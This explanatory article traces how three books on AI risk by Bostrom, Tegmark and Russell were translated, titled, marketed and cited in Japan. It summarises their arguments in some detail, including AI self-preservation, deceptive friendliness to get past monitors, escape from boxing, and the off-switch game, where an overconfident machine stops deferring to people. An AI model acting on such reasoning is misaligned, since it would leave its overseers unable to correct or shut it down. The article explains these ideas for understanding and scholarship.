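# The Japanese reception of Superintelligence, Life 3.0 and Human Compatible

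## What do the three books argue?

*Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark and *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell are English-language books about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Bostrom is a philosopher who wrote his book at the University of Oxford, Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Japanese translations appeared in 2017, 2019 and 2021. By then, Japan already had its own popular writing about machines overtaking people, much of it using the term "singularity". A common claim is that the three books drew far less attention there than this earlier writing.

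A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. The control problem is how people can keep a system more capable than themselves from acting against their interests. Value alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want, including what they have not stated. Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell all think superintelligence is possible and the control problem is unsolved. Bostrom argues that disaster is a plausible default outcome, Tegmark divides alignment into separate tasks, and Russell blames the way his own field, AI, defines intelligence.

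### The singularity is a forecast

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known date for the singularity, 2045. The singularity is the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He took the word from physics because people can see past the singularity about as well as past the event horizon of a black hole. In the book's first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), he calls the period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and expects people to merge with their machines.

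Kurzweil's date for the singularity comes mostly from hardware trends. AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing. One year's new hardware then supplies at least 10²⁶ computations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when a year's new hardware supplies a billion times that. AI Impacts could not see why a billionfold surplus should transform the world when parity in the early 2030s does not. The software must also be ready by then, and for that Kurzweil relies on a second exponential trend, in the understanding of the brain.

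This calculation does not cover what the machines would be trying to do. Kurzweil does discuss dangers, but his leading example is a terrorist who engineers a virus, and his remedy is to put more effort into defences. A control argument is about what would happen to people if a system far more capable than they are existed and pursued some goal. The argument would still hold if that system arrived fifty years later than predicted, but it does require superintelligence to be possible. Writing in *Scientific American* in 2016, Russell answered those who think superintelligence will never come by recalling that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard invented the neutron-induced chain reaction the next day.

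The two kinds of writing also differ over how much anyone can predict. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from *Life 3.0*, notes that the writer Vernor Vinge chose the word "singularity" because nobody can foresee in detail what follows an explosion of machine intelligence. But the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that some of a superintelligent machine's behaviour is predictable almost regardless of its goals, and Bostrom developed that idea. So a reviewer who calls Kurzweil's date of 2045 absurd has not addressed Bostrom's argument.

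### Bostrom: from intelligence explosion to the control problem

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, maps the book's central argument by chapter, which makes it easy to see where a critic could object.

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* begins with the claim that superintelligence is a serious possibility this century. He considers several routes, including brain emulation and genetic enhancement, and thinks machine intelligence is the most plausible. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage 2015), a review for the journal *Futures*, gives Bostrom's formula for the final stretch. The rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard improvement is). Past a certain point the system does most of the improving itself, so each gain adds to the effort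 behind the next. Unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion, a rise from modest ability to superintelligence in a short time. Bostrom does not rule out a slow takeoff, but he argues that a fast or moderate one deserves serious attention because a single project might get far enough ahead to achieve its goals worldwide.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), the paper behind this part of *Superintelligence*, sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore care about nothing except calculating decimals of pi. Bostrom argues that it would not necessarily discover what is morally right and act on it, even if moral facts exist and motivate whoever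 grasps them, because an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty for grasping them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a hedonist who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. The thesis is about logical possibility. In practice, Bostrom thinks engineers would probably find it easier to build a superintelligence with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with a human-like set of values.

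Bostrom's next step is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal, so very different agents have reason to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. An agent that calculates pi can compute more digits if it keeps running and gets more computers. Limiting the goal may not prevent this. An agent built to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for the effort. Bostrom adds qualifications that summaries tend to drop. For instance, an agent may change its own goals to win the trust of partners, and rivals of similar power may make expansion not worth the effort.

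Neither thesis predicts disaster by itself. KIT's map adds the premise that a superintelligence could take control of the Earth's resources, including people. With this premise, Bostrom concludes that human extinction is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. Extinction would not require malice, because people might threaten the system's goal and are made of material it could use.

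Bostrom sorts the candidate solutions to the control problem into two families. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by sealing it off from the internet. He thinks this is unreliable, because a superintelligence could find openings its keepers had not imagined, or talk a keeper into letting it out. Motivation selection shapes what the system is trying to achieve, but it is difficult to specify the right values. Bostrom calls the typical failure "perverse instantiation", in which a system meets only the literal wording of its goal. A system told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy might put electrodes in their brains.

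The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks all this makes the problem look harder than it is. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) grants that Bostrom's thought experiments support the claim that people could do little to stop a superintelligence bent on their extinction, but he denies that they show progress in AI is likely to produce one. He argues that the first machines to act on their own will be clumsy, so people will notice their faults in time to correct them. If a floor-cleaning robot starts ramming people, for example, someone will rewrite its code. On this view, the solution will come from progress in AI, so slowing that progress would only postpone it.

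Bostrom's 2012 paper already contains the best reply to Agar. An agent may behave well because cooperation currently serves its goal, and its behaviour will change when cooperation no longer does. Good conduct in a weak machine is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one will behave, and correcting visible faults may leave the important one untouched. Agar's evidence for clumsiness is also dated, since his main example is Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But his distinction between the two claims is good, and the remaining dispute is whether bad goals become apparent early enough to fix.

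### Tegmark: three stages of life and three parts of alignment

*Life 3.0* covers more ground and takes its title from a classification of life. Tegmark told Ask A Biologist, in its episode *Life 3.0*, that Life 1.0 is something like a bacterium, which learns nothing during its lifetime. People are Life 2.0 because they can learn, which he compares to installing software, as when he added an English module to his native Swedish. Life 3.0 could also redesign its hardware. Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review for *Physics Today*, puts humans today at about 2.1, since they can fit themselves with prostheses but cannot make improved copies of themselves at will.

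Tegmark then describes twelve possible futures, which Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) summarises in a line or two each. Some are comfortable, such as those in which people and machines coexist under property rights, or a hidden "protector god" looks after human happiness while preserving people's feeling of being in charge. In others, people confine a superintelligence and exploit it, or an AI keeps a few humans much as a zoo keeps animals. "Conquerors", in which AI gets rid of humanity by a method people do not understand, is close to Bostrom's default outcome. In three more, superintelligence never arrives, because of a surveillance state, a return to pre-technological life, or human self-destruction by other means. The list prompts readers to consider which future they would prefer, which is a good question for a general reader but separate from whether anyone could bring that future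 about.

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark splits AI alignment into three problems: making an AI learn human goals, adopt them and retain them.

Machines have difficulty learning people's goals because people leave so much unsaid. A passenger who asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible does not want to arrive covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, has a machine infer goals from behaviour. A single action can fit several goals. A firefighter who carries a baby out of a burning house may value the baby's life, or may have gone in to get warm. The hope is that observing many actions will narrow down the possible goals.

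An AI could learn people's goals without adopting them. Tegmark argues that there may be little time to get it to adopt them. While an AI is weak, people can replace its goals, but it cannot yet understand theirs. Once it understands them, it may be strong enough to stop people from replacing its own. A child spends years able to understand its parents' goals but not yet able to resist them, while a rapidly improving AI might pass through that stage in days or hours. Some researchers hope to avoid this problem with "corrigibility", which means designing the system not to care whether people shut it down and change its goals.

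Tegmark doubts that an agent would always protect its final goals. He disagrees on this with Omohundro and, to some extent, Bostrom, who both expect that it would. As an agent comes to understand the world better, it can find that an old goal made no sense. For example, a machine with the goal of getting as many souls as possible into heaven might discover that souls do not exist. Tegmark also notes that people understand the goals their genes gave them but use contraception to get round them. A superintelligence might get round its human-friendly programming in the same way. If he is right, building the first friendly AI does not guarantee a friendly successor, even when that successor is the same machine after some upgrades.

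Tegmark uses a computer game to answer the objection that it is anthropomorphic to expect ambition and self-defence in machines, since these traits evolved in animals under competition and machines are designed by engineers. In the game, a robot's only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. A robot that hits a bomb can't save any more sheep, so it has a reason to avoid bombs. It also has a reason to explore, because it may find a shorter path to the pasture, and to pick up a potion or a gun, because either improves its score. The goal of saving sheep is therefore enough to produce self-preservation and the acquisition of resources, without animal instincts. The example doesn't show how far this behaviour would go in a system whose designers had limited its task and its options, and Tegmark's own warning is about open-ended goals without constraints.

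### Russell: uncertainty and the off switch

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a short statement of the thesis of *Human Compatible*, Russell traces the problem to a "standard model" that measures a machine's intelligence by how well its choices are likely to serve the objective it has. Engineers supply that objective. This works for chess, but in the world outside the laboratory people almost never manage to write down everything they care about, and a more capable machine pursues the mistaken objective more effectively. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* reports his example of a robot that is told to cure cancer and might give everyone tumours so as to have more chances to find a cure. He also argues that social media algorithms that maximise clicks learn to change their users into people whose clicks are easier to predict.

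His alternative rests on three principles. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. The second principle matters most, but only in combination with the third. A machine that can learn nothing more about its objective might as well average the possibilities and treat the result as fixed, which restores the standard model. If more evidence can arrive, the machine has a reason to wait for it.

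The off-switch game makes this precise. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, gives a robot three moves. It can act at once and bypass the human, announce its plan and let her decide, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the set-up with a first move by Nature, in which chance fixes what the action is worth. The human knows the result, but the robot knows only the probabilities.

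Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, a well-informed human allows the good action and stops the bad one, which yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting yields 4 more than acting at once because the human's veto prevents an expected loss of 4. The table varies the robot's confidence and how often the human errs by stopping a good action or allowing a bad one.

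| Robot's belief | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Let the human decide | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10 | 0% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 60% chance of +10 | 10% | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 60% chance of +10 | 40% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Certain of +10 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Certain of +10 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 9 | −1 |

The switch matters to this robot because the human's decision whether to use it provides information. Waiting for that decision has no advantage if the robot is already certain, and less advantage if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty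 and the human's mistakes. Their example of misplaced deference is a self-driving car that lets a toddler, riding alone to preschool, switch it off.

The serious objection to Russell follows from the same arithmetic. With these payoffs, the robot stops deferring once the human errs more often than its own best guess would. If the robot is 60 per cent confident in that guess, she can be wrong up to 40 per cent of the time before it stops deferring, but at 99 per cent confidence the limit falls to 1 per cent. A machine that has studied people closely may therefore stop listening to them when it is most capable.

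Even a robot that knows a person's preferences exactly may lack some fact about the world that she has, so it can still learn from her objection. And if the robot's confidence is accurate, overruling her does serve her interests. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so safety depends on the machine having the right amount of doubt. They also concede that a robot with some other way of learning what people want might disable its off switch, learn what they want, and then decide for itself. Russell lists more open problems, including how a machine should weigh the interests of different people and how to keep it from changing their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

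### Three levels of engagement with the arguments

Writers who discuss books like these engage with the arguments at one of three levels, and English-language reviews supply examples of each.

At the lowest level, a reviewer only mentions the danger, reporting that AI may threaten humanity or that famous people fear it will. Keating mostly stays at this level, although he explains the stages of life with some care. He says that an AI's goals might diverge from humanity's, but his example is terrorists who arm autonomous drones. Those drones would be doing what the terrorists want, whereas the alignment problem would exist even if nobody had bad intentions. Hostile pieces can also be at this level. Brundage complained of op-eds that tried to debunk the worry by listing the limits of present AI, when Bostrom's point was that the safety problem is hard enough to start on decades ahead.

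A review at the second level explains the argument well enough for a reader to reconstruct why a system might resist being switched off even if nobody made it hostile. A review of Bostrom needs to explain both orthogonality and instrumental convergence, as Brundage's does. A review of Tegmark needs to explain the three parts of alignment, because a summary of the twelve futures leaves out the reasoning. A review of Russell needs to connect a machine's uncertainty about its objective with its willingness to accept correction.

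The third level is assessing a premise, or giving a reason to think a particular step is true or false. Brundage collects three such challenges to the intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson argues that innovation is too widely distributed for one project to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace found little evidence that more effort reliably produces faster progress. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suspects that growing complexity may be a barrier for machines, as it may already be for people. The level does not depend on length, enthusiasm or agreement with the author. A short extract on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, reaches the third level with one objection to *Human Compatible*, that machines might need consciousness to have purposes of their own. Russell leaves consciousness aside because "we really do know nothing" about it, though he adds that no behaviour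 requires it.

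## How and when were the books published in Japanese?

The three books came out in Japanese between November 2017 and April 2021, each with a different translator. The National Diet Library, Japan's national library, has detailed records for Bostrom's book (*スーパーインテリジェンス*) and Russell's (*AI新生*). For Tegmark's, the Virtual International Authority File (VIAF), which pools catalogue data from libraries in many countries, gives the Japanese title, the translator and a year.

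| | *Superintelligence* | *Life 3.0* | *Human Compatible* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese main title | スーパーインテリジェンス | LIFE3.0 | AI新生 |
| Publisher | Nihon Keizai Shimbun Shuppansha | Probably Kinokuniya Shoten | Misuzu Shobo |
| Translator (family name first) | Kurahone Akira | Mizutani Jun | Matsui Nobuhiko |
| Japanese edition | November 2017 | December 2019 or January 2020 | April 2021 |
| Length | 717 pages | Unconfirmed | 306 pages, plus 41 of end matter |
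| Price before tax | 2,800 yen | Unconfirmed | 3,500 yen |
| English original | July 2014 | August 2017 | October 2019 |
| Delay | 40 months | 28 or 29 months | 18 months |

VIAF dates *LIFE3.0* to 2020, but December 2019 also circulates. Both may be right, because the date in a Japanese book's colophon is often slightly later than the day it goes on sale, and a book released in the last days of December could easily carry a January date. The VIAF record has no month, so it doesn't settle the question. It also has no publisher, though the publisher is probably Kinokuniya Shoten.

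### The wait for a translation

The Oxford Martin School, in *Superintelligence* (2014), dates Bostrom's English hardback to 3 July 2014, and Penguin Australia dates *Life 3.0* to 29 August 2017. The wait for a Japanese edition after English publication fell from 40 months for Bostrom's book to 18 for Russell's. Russell's book is less than half as long as Bostrom's in Japanese and takes less time to translate, so the shorter wait may not reflect growing interest in the subject. The trend is also weak evidence because it rests on only three books, probably from three publishers.

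The delays put people who read only Japanese one book behind. Bostrom's book appeared in Japanese more than three years after its English publication. By then, *Life 3.0* had been out in English for more than two months, and English-language reviewers were already discussing Tegmark's response to Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence. When *LIFE3.0* appeared in Japanese, *Human Compatible* was already out in English.

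*Life 3.0* appeared in several other languages before Japanese. VIAF lists a German translation from 2017, Swedish, Italian, Spanish and Chinese ones from 2018, and Russian and Polish ones from 2019. Among the dated translations, only the Czech one is as late as the Japanese. The years come from copies that libraries catalogued, so a few may belong to later editions, in which case those translations first came out even earlier. Even if the Japanese translation is dated to December 2019, it came out well after the Chinese editions.

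The Japanese translation of *Human Compatible* came out at about the same time as translations in other countries. *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell leads at Berkeley, lists Japanese, Turkish and Korean editions from 2021 and a Ukrainian one from 2020.

People in Japan who read English did not have to wait for the translations. Oxford University Press offers the English paperback of *Superintelligence* through its Japanese branch, and Japanese AI researchers work with English papers every day. The dates in the table matter mostly for general readers, newspaper reviewers and public libraries.

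### Three kinds of publisher

Nihon Keizai Shimbun Shuppansha was the book-publishing company of the *Nihon Keizai Shimbun*, or Nikkei, Japan's leading business newspaper. Its core customers are managers, investors and others who follow the economy. It was a slightly surprising publisher for *Superintelligence*, a dense work of analytic philosophy that a university press had published in English.

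Russell's *Human Compatible*, by contrast, went from Penguin, a large trade publisher that sold it in English to a general audience, to Misuzu Shobo, a smaller Tokyo house known for serious translated work in the humanities and sciences. Misuzu also published the Japanese translation of the cosmologist John D. Barrow's *Theories of Everything* in December 1999, according to ameqlist's *ジョン・D・バロウ*, part of an online bibliography of translations into Japanese. Buyers of Misuzu books tend to be academics, students and committed readers of non-fiction.

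Kinokuniya Shoten is best known as a chain of bookshops, but it also publishes books, including translated popular science. In April 2013 it published *Reinventing Discovery*, the physicist Michael Nielsen's book on open science, according to ameqlist's *マイケル・ニールセン*. It also serves academic libraries. Kinokuniya's *新刊案内* (2024), a list of new e-books, advertises KinoDen, a service that supplies Japanese scholarly e-books to libraries and charges by the number of people who can read a title at once. *LIFE3.0* would fit on such a list, as a book by a physicist for readers who like science but do not work in it.

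Judging by their prices, Nikkei and Misuzu seem to have had different buyers in mind. Nikkei charged 2,800 yen for Bostrom's 717-page book, or about 4 yen a page, which a publisher can rarely afford to do unless it hopes to sell a good many copies. Misuzu charged 700 yen more for Russell's book, which is half as long, or about 10 yen a page. Publishers set prices like that for a smaller group of buyers who already want the book. This is an inference from two prices, and neither record gives a print run.

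The National Diet Library lists *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* as books for a general audience and gives both the shelf number 007.13, for artificial intelligence within information science. Its only subject heading for *Superintelligence* is "artificial intelligence", while *Human Compatible* also has "science and society". A library that follows this classification shelves *Superintelligence* with books on computing, where someone browsing for philosophy would be unlikely to find it.

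### What the titles say in Japanese

Bostrom's main title, *Sūpā interijensu*, is the English word "superintelligence" written in katakana, the Japanese script for foreign words. The publisher chose this over the Japanese word *chōchinō* (超知能), which combines "super" and "intelligence" and which most readers could understand at sight. The katakana title makes the book easy to match with the English original, but readers have to rely mostly on the subtitle for an explanation.

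The subtitle is *Chōzetsu AI to jinrui no meiun* (超絶AIと人類の命運), or "transcendent AI and the fate of humankind". *Chōzetsu* means "transcendent" or "surpassing everything", and is not a technical term in AI. Japanese music lovers know it from the phrase for transcendental virtuosity, as in Liszt's studies for piano, and in casual speech it is a strong intensifier, a bit like "insanely".

The English subtitle of *Superintelligence*, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, is a fair outline of the book. The Japanese subtitle keeps the drama but refers to the fate of humankind instead of outlining the contents. The most important omission is "Strategies", since much of the book is about solving the control problem. The Japanese subtitle could just as well belong to a forecast that machines will overtake people, so a shopper who had seen Japanese books on the singularity would have had little reason to expect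 a different sort of argument.

The Japanese edition of Tegmark's book keeps the title *LIFE3.0* in Latin letters. Its subtitle, *Jinkō chinō jidai ni ningen de aru to iu koto* (人工知能時代に人間であるということ), means roughly "what it is to be human in the age of artificial intelligence", a nearly exact match for the English *Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Chinese publishers changed the subtitle more. One edition listed in VIAF has humanity's "evolution and rebirth" in the age of AI, and another has its "transformation and rebirth".

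Russell's title changed the most. The Japanese title is *AI shinsei* (AI新生), in which *shinsei*, written with the characters for "new" and "life", means a new life or a rebirth. The subtitle is *Ningen gokan no chinō o tsukuru* (人間互換の知能をつくる). A close English version of the whole is "AI reborn: making human-compatible intelligence".

*Gokan*, written with the characters for "mutual" and "exchange", is the ordinary word for compatible hardware or software, so it keeps Russell's computing joke. But it does not normally describe two people who get on well, as the English word can. A Japanese reader could take *ningen gokan* to mean a machine that can replace a human, as a cheap ink cartridge can replace the maker's own. Russell means a machine that serves what people want, which the cover alone does not make clear.

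The Japanese edition dropped the English subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and with it the word "control". According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's list of translations, the Turkish and Ukrainian editions kept the problem of control in their subtitles, but the Korean edition also left it out. The Korean title is a question about how to make an AI that coexists with humans. The missing phrase is therefore poor evidence of any national reluctance to discuss the subject in Japan. The Japanese wording, "Making human-compatible intelligence", also has the merit of describing Russell's proposal, while the English subtitle describes only the problem.

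In August 2022 the publisher Bungeishunju released an unrelated book with the same title in Latin letters as Russell's, *AI Shinsei*. The University of Tokyo's *Bunshu Shinsho AI Shinsei* shows the later book's title in this form. Written by Kobayashi Ryota and Shinomoto Shigeru under the editorial supervision of Amari Shunichi, it is a 288-page introduction to AI and the social changes that come with it. It is a shinsho, one of the short, cheap paperbacks that Japanese publishers sell in numbered series to introduce a subject. Anyone counting mentions of "AI Shinsei" after that date would need to check which book the writer meant.

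### What the publishers promised buyers

Japanese publishers send short descriptions of their books to an industry database, and the National Diet Library reproduces them. Nikkei's description of *Superintelligence* consists of a question about what on earth will happen when an AI far more intelligent than humans appears, followed by an announcement that a book the whole world is talking about has arrived in Japanese at last. It gives no hint of why such an AI might be dangerous or what anyone could do about it.

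Oxford University Press's English description is much fuller. The publisher compares people's future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, then points out that people get to make the first move and asks whether they could "make an intelligence explosion survivable". It also lists some of Bostrom's proposed tools, such as "boxing methods", which seal a system off from the world, and "tripwires", which shut it down if it shows signs of trouble. English buyers learned from this description that the book was about controlling a superintelligence, while Japanese buyers who had only Nikkei's two lines learned that it was about the arrival of one.

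The comparison is a little unfair to Nikkei, because a database entry has less room than a book jacket, and the paper band wrapped around a Japanese book often carries the main sales pitch. Still, the publisher chose to use those two lines to promote the book's fame abroad, without naming any of its well-known admirers. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, put recommendations from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson at the top of its English notice of the book.

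Misuzu's description of *AI新生* is about as short but contains much more information. It opens with praise from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who calls the book "a novel solution". The rest introduces Russell as an authority on AI research who connects ethics, game theory and algorithms and offers a vision of AI coexisting with people. The mention of game theory is accurate, since the book includes the off-switch game. The word "control" is missing here too, but the buyer at least learns that the book contains a method.

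English-language publishers marketed *Human Compatible* in different ways. Penguin Random House Canada's *Human Compatible* describes the popular fear of superhuman AI as a tidal wave that threatens civilisation, then says that people can avoid disaster and "coexist successfully" with intelligent machines if they rethink AI from the ground up. Misuzu's marketing copy is similarly hopeful. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023) gives a darker description of the UK reissue, saying that superior intelligence would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. It also quotes Kahneman on the book's importance, while Misuzu uses his phrase about a solution.

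The book's English reception gives some support to both approaches. A Penguin paperback of Russell's *Human Compatible* opens with praise from the astronomer Lord Rees, who commends it for avoiding "both hype and scaremongering". Misuzu's calm presentation largely fits that judgement, and it suits a publisher whose readers would distrust a more sensational one.

VIAF has no publisher's description for *LIFE3.0*, so the title is the best evidence of how Japanese buyers first saw the book. Its English-language publishers promoted it with reviewers' praise, mainly for its breadth. Penguin Australia quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who liked that Tegmark reviews many scenarios for jobs, war and politics without pushing one prediction. Penguin Random House quotes the journal *Science*, which presented the book as a companion to *Superintelligence* and recommended the latter for a more detailed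 analysis of the route to superhuman AI. Japanese readers could easily have followed that recommendation, because Bostrom's book had already been on sale in Japan for two years.

Japanese publishers often add a commentary (*kaisetsu*) by a well-known local expert explaining why a foreign book matters to Japanese readers, and library catalogues usually credit its writer. The National Diet Library credits only the author and the translator for both *スーパーインテリジェンス* and *AI新生*, which suggests that neither book had such a commentary. The translators, Kurahone and Matsui, may still have written afterwords, which would not normally be credited separately.

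### The 2025 reissue of *Superintelligence*

The publisher reissued Bostrom's book in two volumes in September 2025, almost eight years after the first edition. By then, a merger within the Nikkei group had changed the publisher's name to Nikkei BP, Nihon Keizai Shimbun Shuppan. The National Diet Library lists the volumes at 435 and 407 pages, priced at 2,500 yen each. Together they cost 5,000 yen before tax, compared with 2,800 yen for the book in 2017.

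Both volumes of the reissue are labelled *shinsōban* (新装版), which means an edition with a new binding or design. Publishers usually label a revised text or new translation differently. Kurahone is still the translator, and the subtitle and the Japanese headings of the opening chapters are unchanged. The total rose from 717 pages to 842, but the pages are a centimetre shorter, so the increase need not mean any new text. The index may have been dropped, since the 2017 record notes a bibliography and an index, while the record for the second volume of the reissue notes only a bibliography.

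The publisher updated its author note on Bostrom. In 2017 it described him as an Oxford professor and the head of the Future of Humanity Institute. In the new note, it describes him as a former Oxford professor who directed the institute from 2005 to 2024 and is now founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

The first volume ends with chapter 9, on the control problem, so it contains Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous and his survey of ways to restrain it. The second volume has the chapters on how a machine might acquire human values and how to choose those values. The split is awkward because someone who buys only the first volume will miss most of what Bostrom says about value alignment.

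The National Diet Library's records contain no reason for the reissue, and the publisher's description is blank in both. The date suggests a commercial reason. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and by 2025 AI companies were using the word "superintelligence" to describe their own goals, so a publisher that already owned a translation with that word on the cover had an obvious reason to reissue it. The 5,000 yen price also suggests that Nikkei expected some buyers to want this book in particular.

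The UK reissue of Russell's book in September 2023 added an afterword, which Matsui's earlier translation does not include. As far as the 2021 record shows, there has been no new Japanese edition. Misuzu may have reprinted *AI新生* without a new catalogue record, since ordinary reprints do not normally get one. The record describes only the paper book, so it does not show whether an e-book exists. VIAF has a single Japanese entry for *LIFE3.0*, which does not settle these questions for that book either.

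## How did Japanese scholars, officials and online writers use the books?

Kumon Shumpei (2017), in *近代の成熟と新文明の出現* ("The maturing of modernity and the emergence of a new civilisation"), explained Bostrom's control problem in detail from the English edition of *Superintelligence*, three months before the Japanese translation came out. Scholars and government advisers who wrote after the translations of the three books often worried about losing control of AI, but they rarely mentioned any of the books. They wrote more about jobs, dignity and how people and machines might live together. This pattern comes from fewer than a dozen documents, too few to show how often Japanese writers cite the books in general.

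### Before the translations

Some Japanese business readers came across Bostrom's name before his book was available in Japanese. Ataka Kazuto, chief strategy officer of Yahoo Japan, and Yano Kazuo, who led AI research at Hitachi, discussed the state of AI in Hitachi's technical journal in *生命に学び，人に寄り添うAI* ("AI that learns from life and stays close to people", 2016). Ataka named Bostrom as head of the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied AI's effects on humanity and how to regulate them. He also mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, and said that Japan should start similar work.

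Neither man mentioned *Superintelligence*, and the conversation soon left Bostrom's subject, moving from hostile machines to hostile people. Ataka asked whether AI combined with robotics might let people build something truly hostile to humans. Yano replied that people can use any technology well or badly, and that AI would need some regulation. Ataka then raised cyberattacks as a more pressing danger, and Yano suggested AI defences modelled on the immune system.

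Kumon, a professor at Tama University who studied the information society, went much further in work published by NIRA, a private policy research institute. He places AI within a history of modern civilisation, which he draws as a series of overlapping S-shaped curves. In his scheme, specialised AI, which already existed, belongs to the mature phase of modern civilisation. General AI would understand meaning, have consciousness and pursue goals it had set for itself, so it would belong to whatever comes after. He wants society to make the most of specialised AI, possibly with a basic income for people who lose their work, and to give up general AI.

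Much of Kumon's case for giving it up comes from Bostrom. Kumon begins with Bostrom's warning against picturing a superintelligence as a very clever person. A machine's motives might differ from human ones more than an alien's would, because the alien, like humans, would have evolved. Kumon then turns to instrumental convergence, with the examples of a machine that calculates pi and another that counts grains of sand. Either might end up converting people into "computronium", matter arranged for computing.

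Kumon then considers the obvious remedies. People could keep the machine sealed off until it proved harmless, but a hostile system might act friendly while it was weak and get past its monitors. People could give it a good goal, but it might meet that goal in ways they didn't intend. Extending Bostrom's smiling example, Kumon says that a machine forbidden to touch anyone's facial muscles may stimulate the part of the brain that moves them. If it is told to act so that it feels no guilt, it may destroy the part of itself that produces guilt. Kumon also explains why Bostrom expects a fast takeoff to leave one system in charge, and why that system's early behaviour would be a poor guide to how it would behave once nobody could stop it.

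A reader who had never opened *Superintelligence* could reconstruct its argument from these pages, which puts Kumon at least at the second level of engagement. He also assesses the premise that general AI will arrive. Following the science writer George Zarkadakis, he doubts that specialised systems will grow into a general mind by themselves, and he cannot believe that anyone will build one within 20 or 30 years. He thinks a new approach might eventually succeed, though, so he considers the danger real but distant.

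Kumon argues that if nobody can rule out extinction, almost the only option left is a worldwide agreement to stop or ban the development of general AI, an idea he also takes from Zarkadakis. Bostrom does not draw this conclusion, and he spends a good part of his book on how people might give a machine acceptable values. Kumon's account of Bostrom covers the difficulty of designing a reward function, the measure of success that a system tries to maximise, but leaves out most of the strategies Bostrom discusses.

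A ban would also need everyone to join. Kumon mentions Yamakawa Hiroshi, who ran a laboratory working towards general AI at the internet company Dwango. Yamakawa worried that Japan would slow its own research if it alone tightened its rules.

Kumon's report also contains a Japanese answer to value alignment. Yamamoto Issei, who wrote the shogi program Ponanza, thought superintelligence was certain to arrive by the end of the century, having learned its ethics from people. He thought whether it was dangerous would depend on how people had behaved, so he advised them to be as good as possible, including on the internet. This is a serious idea, since a system that learns from human behaviour will learn the bad parts too. But it addresses only the first of Tegmark's three problems, learning human goals, and not adopting or retaining them. Kumon describes the theory a few pages before he discusses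 Bostrom but does not compare the two.

### Scholars after 2017

Nishigaki Toru's *AI原論* ("Principles of AI", 2018) denies that machines will surpass human intellect. It appears to be arguing against Kurzweil rather than Bostrom, since Yamamoto Katsuya's chapter-by-chapter review names Kurzweil as the book's opponent and does not mention Bostrom.

According to Yamamoto Katsuya's account, Nishigaki distinguishes machines from living things. A machine gets its operating rules from outside, and people can in principle inspect them, whereas a living thing changes its own rules as it adapts, and even how it changes them is hidden from outside observers. Nishigaki therefore does not count any AI that runs on a program as autonomous. He also finds a contradiction in Kurzweil's hope of reaching superhuman knowledge by copying the brain, because the human brain is itself imperfect.

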